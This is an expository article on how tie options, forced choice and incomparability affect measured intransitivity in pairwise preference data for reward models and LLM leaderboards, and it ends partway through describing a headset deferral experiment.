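# Ties, forced choice and incomparability in pairwise preference judgments

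## What a pairwise judgment can and cannot record

A pairwise preference judgment is an answer to the question of which of two things is better. Psychologists have modelled such judgments since the 1920s, partly because people find it easier to compare two items than to rank a long list. Developers of language models now collect them in bulk. A person, or another language model, reads two responses to the same request and names the better one. The answers are then used to train a reward model (a program that learns to score responses as the raters would) or to rank models on a public leaderboard. Both uses involve turning the comparisons into one score per response or per model. If a rater puts A above B, B above C and C above A, no set of scores can reproduce all three verdicts. This pattern is called intransitivity, and how much of it researchers find depends partly on which answers the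 interface allows.

In an example annotation task, a user writes that a vet has just diagnosed her old dog with kidney disease, and asks what to expect. One response warmly acknowledges the shock, describes the coming months in general terms and suggests what to ask at the next appointment. The other precisely sets out the stages of the disease, the blood values that define them and the usual course of each, but offers no comfort. Both are good, and the user plausibly needs both the comfort and the detail. After reading each response twice, the rater cannot rank them.

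### Four answer formats

Under forced choice, the rater must name one of the two answers as better. A rater who finds neither better might pick the warm answer because it came first, and the database would record "warm beats exact". A rater firmly convinced that warmth matters more here would produce the same entry. Researchers also use forced choice with language models. The procedure in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows each pair in both orders, under randomly drawn letters, and discards any completion that does not pick one of the two, so a reply of "neither is better" would not be counted. Repeated queries help a little, since an even split is weak evidence that the model has no firm preference, but a model that always chose whichever item came first would give the same split.

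A tie option adds an answer such as "equal" or "no preference", which the rater would choose here. Whether that answer is accurate depends on the wording. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), "Tie" means that both responses are equally good for the stated criterion, and this rater does not believe that. The same instructions make correctness the primary consideration and let politeness or fluency count only between responses that otherwise tie. Under that rule the rater might be able to choose, because the exact answer wins if it is also the more correct one. The instructions have then settled how to weigh warmth against precision, and the label does not record the rater's own difficulty in weighing them. Many datasets leave the tie option out. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes allowing indifference as uncommon in human preference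 data, because a verdict of "neither" seems to convey nothing useful about the two responses.

With a graded margin, the rater states how much better one response is. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistical literature, describes a five-grade scale that runs from strong preference for one item through "no preference" to strong preference for the other. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons for training reward models, offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction but no tie. Their guidelines tell a rater who considers the responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. If the exact answer is shorter, a rater who sees a tie and a rater who sees a small but real advantage in the exact answer both click "slightly better" for it.

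The finished HelpSteer3 data still contains ties. Wang and colleagues collect three to five annotations per pair, average the three that agree most, and round to the nearest integer. If two raters slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, the average is one third, which rounds to zero, so the dataset lists the pair as "A = B" although no rater chose that. Wang and colleagues exclude these pairs when they train reward models.

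A both-bad option lets the rater declare that neither response is acceptable. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. Visitors who are unsure can click "tie" or "both are bad" instead. The rater with the two good answers about the dog would click "tie", because "both are bad" is false. The extra button adds information about absolute quality, which comparisons alone do not provide. As Cattelan points out, two people can give the same comparisons even if one dislikes every item and the other likes them all. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, replaces the plain tie with "Both Good" and "Both Bad". "Both Good" would suit the rater rather well, since it is true of both answers and does not imply that they are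 equal.

Designers do not always record the quality level of a pair separately from other judgments. The instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) list "Tie" and "Both Fail" as separate labels, while *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* has a single label, "Both bad / cannot judge", for pairs that are unacceptable and pairs that the annotator cannot judge. Converting votes to scores can lose more information. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of arena votes, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a "both bad" vote as 0.

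Participants can also judge each response separately instead of comparing responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Any format that records only a winner would lose that information. But when two responses are both marked acceptable, the marks don't show which is better, or whether either is.

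### What can lie behind "no preference"

Suppose the rater has clicked "tie". At least five different states could have led to that click.

- The responses are equally good, meaning precisely equal in value, so that any real improvement to one would make it the better one.
- One response is better, but by less than the rater's threshold, the smallest quality difference that the rater notices or is willing to report.
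- The responses are incomparable: neither is better, and they are not equally good either. Warmth and exactness both count, and there is no exchange rate between them that would make the totals come out equal. A small improvement to one response need not make it better than the other.
- The comparison is indeterminate, because "better" has no settled meaning in this task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. A single rater can waver between those readings too; the exact answer wins on one and the warm answer on the other.
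- The rater did not read the pair carefully and has nothing to report.

Incomparable and indeterminate pairs are easy to confuse. A clearer instruction about what "better" means could resolve an indeterminate comparison, but it would not help with a pair that is incomparable under that instruction.

Careless responses occur in real surveys. In a survey that Cattelan uses as a running example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities two at a time. For Paris against Milan, 32 students reported no preference and another 91 overlooked the question. If the researchers had coded blanks as "no preference", the count for that pair would have risen from 32 to 123. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Careless respondents like these can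 also pick a winner instead of leaving a blank or reporting a tie.

Ties can come from the rating scale as well as from the rater. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the language model GPT-5 scored responses one at a time, and about two thirds of all pairs received identical scores. The experimenters then took 3,662 of these tied pairs where a reference judgment favored one response, and asked GPT-5 directly which was better, still allowing a tie. It named a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy against the reference. Most of those ties therefore probably came from coarse scoring rather than from an inability to tell the responses apart.

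Two analyses of arena votes suggest different answers about which state usually lies behind a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each and found a median tie rate of 11.4%. Ties were more frequent where the two models were closer (a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and estimated margin), as one would expect if voters click "tie" when the difference is too small to see. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual votes from three arena datasets in which 30–40% were draws. In the largest dataset, draws were almost unrelated to how close the models' ratings were. The query mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated very easy and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones.

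Some of the disagreement may come from the unit of analysis, and some from whether "both are bad" counts as a draw. Tang and colleagues challenge the assumption that a draw makes two *models* equal. When a strong and a weak model both name the capital of France correctly, the two *responses* may well be equally good. Real equality is more likely on an easy factual question like this than on the question about the dog, but the vote file uses the same label for both. The file also omits some undecided visitors, because LMArena (the site's later name) tells people they need not vote if they are unsure.

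*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that offered separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". Contractors compared clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The system stored a tie as a half-and-half preference and removed "can't tell" pairs from the data. The paper describes the removed pairs as incomparable, but the instructions tell contractors to click "can't tell" if they do not understand a clip or find it hard to evaluate, and give the example of a pendulum that has swung off the side of the screen. A rater torn between warmth and exactness could click the same button as a rater who could not see what was happening, and the click would not distinguish the two cases.

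Forced choice hides all five states, and this can distort a group's decision. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gives the example of a community that must choose between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora consider the two projects equally good. If each must name one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which then wins by two votes to one although nobody prefers it. In Gerasimou's laboratory experiment, 138 people chose between bundles of gift cards and could select more than one. On menus of two bundles, they selected both 16% of the time. Gerasimou interprets these double selections as indifference. This interpretation assumes that people can always rank two options or call them equal, so it does not rule out that some participants found the bundles incomparable.

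### Three kinds of transitivity

Transitivity is a rule about triads, which are sets of three responses with a judgment on each of the three pairs. When ties are allowed, the rule has three versions.

- For strict preference: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A cyclic triad, in which C beats A, breaks this rule. So does a mixed triad, in which A and C tie.
- For ties: if A ties B and B ties C, then A ties C. An inequality triad, in which A and C do not tie, breaks this rule.
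- For the two combined: count A as "at least as good as" B whenever A beats B or ties with it. When A is at least as good as B in this sense, it must also be at least as good as any response C that B beats or ties with.

If each response has a single score and equal scores mean a tie, the judgments must follow the combined rule. All three defective triads break it. In the mixed triad, A and C tie, so C is at least as good as A. Since A beats B, C should also be at least as good as B, but B beats C.

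Whether a broken rule is an inconsistency depends on what the ties meant. Suppose a rater ties A with B, ties B with C, and says that A beats C. If the ties meant "equally good", she has contradicted herself. If they meant "below my threshold", she has not, because two differences too small for her to notice can add up to one that she does notice. If they meant "incomparable", neither member of a tied pair is at least as good as the other, so the combined rule, which assumes that one is, does not apply. The recorded judgments are the same in all three cases. Under forced choice, she would have had to pick a winner in both tied pairs, and the three judgments would have formed either a ranking or a cycle.

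Pooling judgments by majority can produce a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Two questions remain. How much does measured intransitivity change when researchers change only the format and keep the raters and responses the same? And when a rater reports no preference, can researchers tell which state the rater is in by slightly improving one response and asking again? They could, for example, give the exact answer a line of reference or cut one kind sentence from the warm answer.

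## Counting intransitive judgments with and without ties

To measure how much a format changes intransitivity, researchers need a way to count intransitive judgments. The standard measure is a coefficient that the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith proposed in 1940 for forced-choice data. It does not work for data with ties, and the obvious ways to adapt it also have problems.

### The consistency coefficient

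Under forced choice, as *Extracting preference relations from data* points out, every pair has exactly one winner, so a triad has only two possible shapes, a ranking or a cycle. Let n be the number of items and d the number of cyclic triads among them. The coefficient is

ζ = 1 − d / d_max

where d_max, the largest number of cyclic triads that n items can have, is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. A rater with no cycles scores 1, and a rater with as many as possible scores 0. Four items allow at most two cyclic triads, five items allow five, and six allow eight.

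Counting each item's wins gives the maximum number of cycles. Every triad that forms a ranking has exactly one item that beats the other two, so an item with w wins comes first in w(w − 1)/2 of these triads. The number of cycles is the total number of triads minus the sum of these counts over all items. It is largest when every item has about the same number of wins. With four items and six comparisons, the most even split is two items with two wins each and two with one win each, which leaves two cycles among the four triads.

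*Elimination-by-Aspects Models*, Wickelmaier's manual for a software package for choice data, reprints an example from the 1940 paper in which a dog chose between six foods, two at a time. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. That makes 15 ranked triads and 5 cycles, for a coefficient of 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Wickelmaier describes this as moderate consistency, which is generous, since a dog choosing at random would also average five cycles. Four of the five cycles depend on one odd choice, apple over meat, because meat beat every other food and apple lost to all the others. If the dog had picked meat over apple, one cycle would remain and the coefficient would be 0.875.

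Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give an extreme example of this in *Transitivity of Preferences*, a critical review of research on intransitive choice. Suppose a rater compares shapes numbered from 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher number, with a single exception. If the exception is 0 over 2, there is one cycle. If it is 0 over 101, there are 100, though in both cases the rater is one verdict away from a perfect ranking. If the exception is 0 over 1, there are no cycles, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking gives another ranking. So an arbitrary verdict on one isolated close pair, where a rater would have liked to click "tie", adds no cycles. Close calls produce cycles only when two close pairs have a response in common.

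### Seven kinds of triad

When the rater may also answer "equal", there are seven shapes instead of two. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, counts four as consistent and three as inconsistent. The last column below gives the number of ways each shape can arise, out of the 27 ways to answer three questions with three options each.

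| Triad | Judgments | Transitive? | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A beats B, B beats C, A beats C | Yes | 6 |
| One winner above a tie | A beats B and C, which tie | Yes | 3 |
| A tie above one loser | A and B tie, and both beat C | Yes | 3 |
| All tied | Every pair ties | Yes | 1 |
| Cyclic | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | No | 2 |
| Mixed | A beats B, B beats C, A ties C | No | 6 |
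| Inequality | A ties B, B ties C, A and C do not tie | No | 6 |

Allowing ties also raises the maximum number of intransitive triads. With four items, if A beats B, C beats D and the other four pairs are tied, each of the four triads contains one win and two ties, so all four are inequality triads. Forced choice allows at most two cyclic triads among four items. Kułakowski proves that the same structure gives the maximum for longer lists, with the items split into two equal halves, every pair across the halves tied, and each half made as cyclic as possible. Up to six items, this makes every triad intransitive. As the list grows, the maximum share of intransitive triads falls towards 81.25%, compared with 25% under forced choice.

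Kułakowski's generalised index keeps the old form and replaces both numbers:

ζ_g = 1 − (intransitive triads of all three kinds) / (the most that n items can have when ties are allowed)

The denominator is 4 for four items, 10 for five, 20 for six and 33 for seven. Kułakowski writes at one point that a maximally inconsistent set scores 1, but his formula gives it 0. His worked example has five items and two ties. One of its ten triads is cyclic, three are mixed and one is an inequality triad, so the index is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. If the same rater had to pick winners in the two tied pairs, the old coefficient would be 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 or 0.2, depending on the picks.

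The index gives every intransitive triad the same weight. It also assumes that a tie means "equally preferred", which can be badly wrong. For example, the two answers about the dog with kidney disease might each have a plain version and a slightly improved one. A rater who finds warmth and exactness incomparable prefers the improved warm answer to the plain one and the improved exact answer to the plain one, and ties every warm answer with every exact one. This rater scores 0 because those verdicts are the worst case for four items, even though there is nothing confused about them.

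A fixed threshold on a single quality score could not have produced this pattern. Suppose A beats B and C beats D by more than the threshold, as above. Since A does not beat D, D must score higher than B. C is then also more than a threshold above B and should have beaten it. So although the index does not distinguish between inequality triads, the way they combine can still rule out one explanation for a tie.

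### What random answers would produce

A count of intransitive triads is hard to interpret unless we know how many a rater would produce by answering at random. Under forced choice, random answers to a triad's three comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so 25% of triads would be intransitive by chance.

If the rater picks at random among three answers, all 27 patterns in the table are equally likely. Two are cyclic, six are mixed and six are inequality triads, so 14 of the 27, or 52%, are intransitive. This is about twice the rate under forced choice, although the rater picks at random in both cases.

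Real raters seldom tie a third of all pairs, so it helps to let the tie rate vary. Suppose each pair independently ends in a tie with probability t, and otherwise each side wins with probability (1 − t)/2. Each cyclic pattern needs three wins, each mixed pattern two wins and a tie, and each inequality pattern one win and two ties. Multiplying by the number of patterns gives

- cyclic: 2 × ((1 − t)/2)³ = (1 − t)³/4
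- mixed: 6 × t × ((1 − t)/2)² = 3t(1 − t)²/2
- inequality: 6 × t² × (1 − t)/2 = 3t²(1 − t)

and the chance rate of intransitivity is the sum of the three.

| Tie rate | Cyclic | Mixed | Inequality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 2.7% | 33.1% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 19.2% | 9.6% | 41.6% |
| 33.3% | 7.4% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 51.9% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 18.8% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
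| 80% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 38.4% | 43.4% |

The total peaks just below 60%, at a tie rate of about 55%. It falls below the forced-choice figure only when the rater ties more than 90% of pairs.

Tie rates in real data fall on the steep part of this curve. In the Vienna survey that Cattelan analyses, 11% of all answers were "no preference", ranging from 6% for London against Barcelona to 22% for Milan against Barcelona. At an 11% tie rate, random answers would make 34% of triads intransitive. In the arena datasets where Tang and colleagues found 30–40% draws, random answers would make 50–56% of triads intransitive.

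So raw rates from the two formats cannot be compared directly. If a forced-choice study and a study in which raters tie a third of the pairs both report that 20% of triads are intransitive, the forced-choice raters are at four fifths of their chance level, which is poor, while the others are at about two fifths of theirs. Even the direction of the difference depends on which triads the researchers count. When a random rater is given a tie button and uses it a third of the time, the share of cyclic triads falls from 25% to 7%, but the share of all intransitive triads rises from 25% to 52%. Two research teams could therefore report opposite effects of ties on intransitivity, even though the raters were answering at random.

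Both coefficients divide by the maximum, but this does not fix the problem. For five items, random answers give an average of 0.50 on the old coefficient and 0.48 on the generalised one (with three equally likely answers). For ten items, the averages are 0.25 and 0.43. The same score therefore means different things in the two formats, and the gap depends on the number of items.

Another option is to count only triads without ties. If raters answer at random, 25% of these triads are cyclic whatever the tie rate, which is the same baseline as in forced choice. But the sample is biased, because raters have removed the pairs they found hardest to separate by calling them ties. A low rate of cycles may only reflect how easy the remaining comparisons were.

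The chance formula assumes that the three verdicts in a triad are independent and that all pairs are equally likely to tie. Neither assumption holds for a rater who is paying attention. A careful rater with a threshold can produce many inequality triads without answering any question at random. The baseline therefore shows how far an observed rate is from noise, but subtracting it from that rate would not leave the "real" intransitivity.

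### Counting sets instead of triads

Some recent work on language-model judges counts larger groups of responses. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge* (a different team from the one behind HelpSteer3), define a non-transitivity ratio. They take every set of k responses and calculate the share of these sets that contain at least one violation:

NTR_k = (sets of k responses with any violation) / (all sets of k responses)

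They recognise two kinds of violation. "Inequality inconsistency" is the inequality triad. "Circular inconsistency" means that A beats B, B beats C, and C does not lose to A. This condition allows a tie between A and C, so it covers mixed triads as well as cyclic ones. With k = 3, the ratio is the share of triads that are intransitive.

Wang and colleagues report the ratio for k = 4 and k = 5, arguing that sets of three contain too few triads to tell judges apart. A set of four contains four triads and a set of five contains ten, and a single violation makes the whole set count as intransitive. If a set of four contains a violation, so does every set of five that includes it. Within a single collection of fully compared responses, the ratio therefore never falls as k grows, and it usually rises. With GPT-4o as the judge and their standard method, they report 11.7% for sets of four and 24.3%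 for sets of five.

The chance baselines also rise. Under forced choice, a set of k items is transitive only if its verdicts form one of the k! possible rankings. When ties are allowed, items may share a place, so there are 13 possible rankings for three items, 75 for four and 541 for five.

| Set size | Random forced choice | Three equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 89.7% |
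| 5 | 88.3% | 99.1% |

A ratio for one set size does not convert exactly into a ratio for another. A set of four with a violation can have anywhere from one to four intransitive triads, so if 11.7% of such sets contain a violation, the share of intransitive triads could be anything from 2.9% to 11.7%. Comparing that 11.7% directly with a triad rate from another study could therefore be off by a factor of up to four, apart from any effect of the difference in formats.

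### When the same rater answers again and again

All these counts use one judgment per pair. People often change their answer when they see the same pair again, so psychologists who test for intransitivity usually repeat each comparison and analyze how often each option is chosen. The usual criterion is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

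The psychologist Amos Tversky made this test famous in 1969. He showed eight people each pair from a set of five gambles 20 times and made them choose one gamble every time. Some of them violated the criterion, and he concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that the conclusion does not follow, using the example of an adviser who chooses where to meet her student three times a week. Out of 30 choices between each pair of places, she chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. That violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. From the first building the order is center, library, coffee shop; from the second it is library, coffee shop, center; from the third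 it is coffee shop, center, library. Her preferences are transitive each day, and the cycle comes from adding up the days, just as a majority vote can cycle when every voter is consistent. A rater who puts warmth first in one session and accuracy first in the next could produce the same kind of cycle among three responses.

Their alternative is a mixture model. It assumes that a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, and that the ranking may change from one moment to the next. Write P(A,B) for the proportion of occasions on which the person chooses A over B. The model then requires, for every three options,

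P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

The rule holds because someone who prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90% must hold both preferences together on at least 80%, and on those occasions must prefer A to C. An adviser with those two rates who chose A over C only 70% of the time would break the rule (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1), although she satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. The first adviser satisfies the rule, with a sum of exactly 1, so a person can pass either test while failing the other.

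When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the new test to Tversky's data, only one of his eight participants violated the model significantly, even though Tversky had selected those eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitivity. They then ran their own version with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the model significantly, both from the same student. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same test to 15 choices per pair by people with this brain damage and found that their preferences were transitive, though unstable.

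Passing this test is weaker evidence than it may appear, because perfectly random choice also passes. Each data set in the students' experiment contained 200 triads (20 rounds of ten), so coin flips would produce about 50 cycles. One student had 55 cycles on one set of gambles and still did not violate the model significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues present cases like this as proof that counting cycles is uninformative, but the case also shows a gap in their own test. A person who flips a coin every time has all proportions near one half, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is below 1. Those proportions fit the model as an equal mixture of all possible rankings.

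Birnbaum, another psychologist, disputes the assumption that people draw a new ranking for each choice. In his approach, a person keeps one true set of preferences throughout a block of trials, and answers vary because of random errors. Proportions cannot always show which account is right. Suppose a rater answers with the cycle A over B over C over A in half of all sessions and with the reverse cycle in the other half. Every proportion is one half, so the rater passes the mixture test despite giving a cycle in every session. Birnbaum also questioned whether repeated choices are independent, as the mixture test requires. In *Reply* (2013), Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, argued that his tests of independence have unknown error rates and that their results do not replicate within the same participant. Whoever is right about independence, researchers can look for repeated cycles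 only if the dataset keeps each session's verdicts together instead of reporting only proportions.

Forced choice makes intransitive judgments harder to count. If a rater is indifferent between two options, the proportion of choices for each approaches one half, where a few chance results can tip the majority. Repeating the comparison an odd number of times does not help, because each option is still equally likely to win the majority. Someone indifferent among five options would show at least one majority cycle 88% of the time, however many rounds the experiment had. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend avoiding forced choice in tests of transitivity and letting people report indifference.

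Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, followed that advice. They let participants report indifference and modeled the choices as a mixture of weak orders, which are rankings that allow ties. The model is demanding because only 541 of the 59,049 possible patterns for five items are weak orders, the same 541 that the non-transitivity ratio does not count as intransitive. They found that people's choices generally fit the model, and advised against further work on intransitive theories of choice. Many triads could still count as intransitive despite the good fit, because the model lets the ranking change between questions. A person can tie A with B under one ranking, tie B with C under another and prefer A to C under a third.

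Lexicographic semiorders, which use thresholds, are also an alternative to weak orders. In a lexicographic semiorder, a person compares two options on the most important quality first and moves to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. Suppose accuracy comes first and a one-point difference is negligible. Response A scores 1 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, B scores 2 and 2, and C scores 3 and 1. A beats B on warmth and B beats C on warmth, but C beats A on accuracy because two points are enough to matter. A rater who follows this rule without guessing produces a cyclic triad every time. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), in *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences*, compared weak orders and lexicographic semiorders as mixture models of choices with three possible answers.

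## What happens when raters must pick a winner

A rater who cannot rank two responses but must choose one can pick at random or follow a rule. Random picks produce cycles at a rate that depends on whether the responses are equally good or incomparable. A rule can eliminate the cycles, which makes the data look as if the rater had found every pair easy.

### Picking at random

A rater who must pick a winner in each pair of three equally good responses, and chooses at random, produces a cyclic triad (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) a quarter of the time.

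Suppose a rater compares the plain warm answer about the dog (x), the same answer with one useful sentence added (x+), and the exact answer (y). The rater can see that x+ is better than x.

If x and y are equally good, x+ is better than y as well as x, because any real improvement breaks a tie between equals. The rater has to choose at random only between x and y. x+ ranks first whichever they pick, so the three choices can't form a cycle.

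If y is incomparable with both x and x+, she needs two coins, and the four results are equally likely.

| x against y | x+ against y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| x wins | x+ wins | Ranking: x+, x, y |
| y wins | x+ wins | Ranking: x+, y, x |
| y wins | y wins | Ranking: y, x+, x |
| x wins | y wins | Cycle: x+ beats x, x beats y, y beats x+ |

She produces a cycle a quarter of the time, the same rate as for three equally good responses. A threshold could have the same effect, because an extra sentence is easy to spot when x and x+ are side by side but may be too small to affect the choice between x+ and a very different answer. A cycle in this triad is therefore evidence against exact equality, but it does not show that the responses are incomparable.

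The figure of a quarter also assumes that the coin flips are fair and independent. If the rater picks x over y with probability p and, independently, x+ over y with probability q, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − q). A rater who leans towards warmth and picks the warm answer 80% of the time in both comparisons produces a cycle 16% of the time. A rater who remembers her first pick and sticks with the same side never produces a cycle. If she alternates to be fair to both styles, she produces a cycle half the time.

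Adding an improved exact answer gives the four responses from the earlier example, in which a rater who could report ties scored 0 on Kułakowski's index. If she had to pick winners, she would flip a coin for each of the four pairs of a warm answer and an exact one. Six of the 16 possible outcomes are rankings. On average she produces one cycle, out of a maximum of two, so her average consistency coefficient is 0.5. A rater who flipped a coin for all six pairs would have the same average. If the two plain answers had been equally good, and the two improved ones too, the rater who flipped coins only for ties would have scored 1 every time.

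### Falling back on a rule

Suppose instead that the rater picks the longer response whenever she cannot rank a pair. If she cannot rank any two of three responses, length decides all three comparisons, and her choices are transitive as long as the lengths differ. Her choices are also transitive for x, x+ and y. The added sentence makes x+ both better and longer than x, so all three choices follow length, even though she could not rank y against either of the others.

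This only works if the rule does not conflict with her real preferences. Suppose the warm answer (x) has 300 words, the exact answer (y) has 250, and the improved warm answer (x+) is x cut to 200. Then x beats y because it is longer, y beats x+ for the same reason, and x+ beats x on quality, so she will produce a cycle every time. If a rater instead applied the HelpSteer3-Preference tie rule (prefer the *shorter* response) to incomparable responses, improvements that add words could cause a cycle.

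A rater whose real preferences are transitive but have gaps can always find a rule for filling them that avoids cycles, because any such set of preferences can be extended into a complete ranking. Here, the rater could always choose warm answers over exact ones and still prefer the improved version within each style. A low rate of cycles therefore does not show that the responses were comparable. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that the data from many studies of intransitivity fit transitive preferences, but so would the choices of people who had gaps in their preferences and filled them the same way each time.

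Raters may follow a rule without being aware of it. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a theoretical paper on rational choice with incomplete preferences, discusses "coherent arbitrariness", people's tendency to give an arbitrary first answer and then keep later answers consistent with it. An annotator who happened to choose the warmer response in her first hard pair, and then treated that as her policy, would make very consistent choices.

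Raters may also follow a rule of picking whichever response appears first on the screen. If the interface always shows responses in the same order, such as A before B before C, their choices form a ranking. If it shuffles each pair, their choices are random, and on average a quarter of the triads are cyclic. Researchers can detect this habit by showing the same pair in both orders, but that check won't detect a habit of picking the longer response, because changing the order doesn't change which response is longer.

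### Can a cycle be rational?

Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argued that intransitive choices can be rational when preferences are incomplete, meaning that the person cannot rank some of the options. If so, a cycle doesn't always mean that someone was careless or confused, though researchers often read it that way. Mandler restates the argument in the introduction to his book *Economics without Preferences* (2025).

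The standard objection to intransitivity is the money pump. Someone who has C and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small sum to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C, and would end up with C again and less money. Mandler accepts this as a reason why judgments about what is better should be transitive, but denies that it applies to all choices, because people must often choose between things they have not managed to rank.

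Suppose x, x+ and y were possessions a person could trade. If she swapped freely whenever she could not rank two items, she might trade x+ for y and then y for x, and end up worse off. Mandler's remedy is for her to keep what she has unless the alternative is definitely better. If she owns y, she declines x+. If she owns x, she declines y but accepts x+. An observer who treated each choice as a preference would record y over x+, x over y, and x+ over x, which is a cyclic triad. Yet the rule that produces this cycle also keeps her from trading her way to something worse.

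Mandler himself counts her choices from both starting points. She keeps y when offered x+ and would keep x+ when offered y, so he treats the pair as a revealed indifference. Counted this way, the pattern is an inequality triad instead of a cycle, but it is still intransitive. His earlier chapter, *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001), is subtitled "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both". A rational person's preferences may be incomplete if "preference" means her judgment, but if it means whatever she chooses, they are complete and may be cyclic. In their general theory of choice for such cases, Nishimura and Ok (2018) also allow hard pairwise choices to make revealed preferences intransitive.

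Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that a theory which permits cycles can't explain just any behavior, because a single set of judgments has to account for all of a person's choices over time. In the example, she may choose or reject y but should never give up x+ for x. Annotation data allow the same check. If a rater's cycles all involve pairs of very different responses, and she always picks the improved version of a response over the plain one, incomplete preferences are a plausible explanation. If she often picks the plain version, carelessness is more likely.

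Mandler's argument applies only partly to annotation, because a rater owns neither response and so has no holdings to lose through a bad series of swaps. A cycle among unranked responses still need not mean that her judgments contradict each other. But the argument does not show that anyone has to choose intransitively, since a fixed ranking that respected a person's real preferences would protect their holdings just as well. A developer who has to turn the rater's verdicts into scores would certainly prefer a fixed ranking.

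A single forced verdict can't show whether the rater was indifferent between the two items or unable to rank them. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, finds no behavioral difference between the two in one-off choices. The difference appears in sequences of trades. Swapping items she is indifferent between never leaves her worse off, but swapping items she cannot rank can, as when she trades x+ for y and then y for x, which is worse than x+.

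Mandler thinks that exact indifference is very rare. In the *Introduction* he imagines Jamie and Pat choosing a movie, each telling the other to decide because they are indifferent. Two options would almost never have exactly the same value in the textbook model of preferences, so he concludes that people who say they are indifferent are usually unable to rank the options. If that were true of annotation, most pairs that raters could not decide would be incomparable, and coin flips on them could produce cycles even when one response was an improved version of another. But Jamie and Pat might instead see a difference that falls below the threshold at which they would bother to choose. Exact equality is also more likely between short factual answers, such as two that name the capital of France.

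### Forced choice against paid deferral

The decision theorists Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, one in 2013–14 and one in 2018, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they are free not to choose. They knew of no earlier experiment that had tested this (*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, 2022).

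Participants chose among five headsets of similar price. Some were basic models from famous brands, while others had better features but less familiar brand names. Each participant saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. The forced group had to pick one from every menu, while the free group could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

Participants could lose money by deferring. At the end, the computer drew one menu for each participant, who had to make a final choice from it. One participant in four won the chosen headset and a cash allowance of £7 in the first experiment or £8 in the second. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 or £0.50 of the allowance, and winners who changed an earlier pick lost £4 or £6. In the first experiment, participants could try on the headphones before the final choice, so some may have deferred to learn more. In the second experiment, they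 could not try them on, and the amount of deferral did not differ significantly.

After exclusions, there were 128 participants in the forced groups and 154 in the free groups. About a third of the free participants (54) deferred at least once, and these participants deferred on nearly half of their menus.

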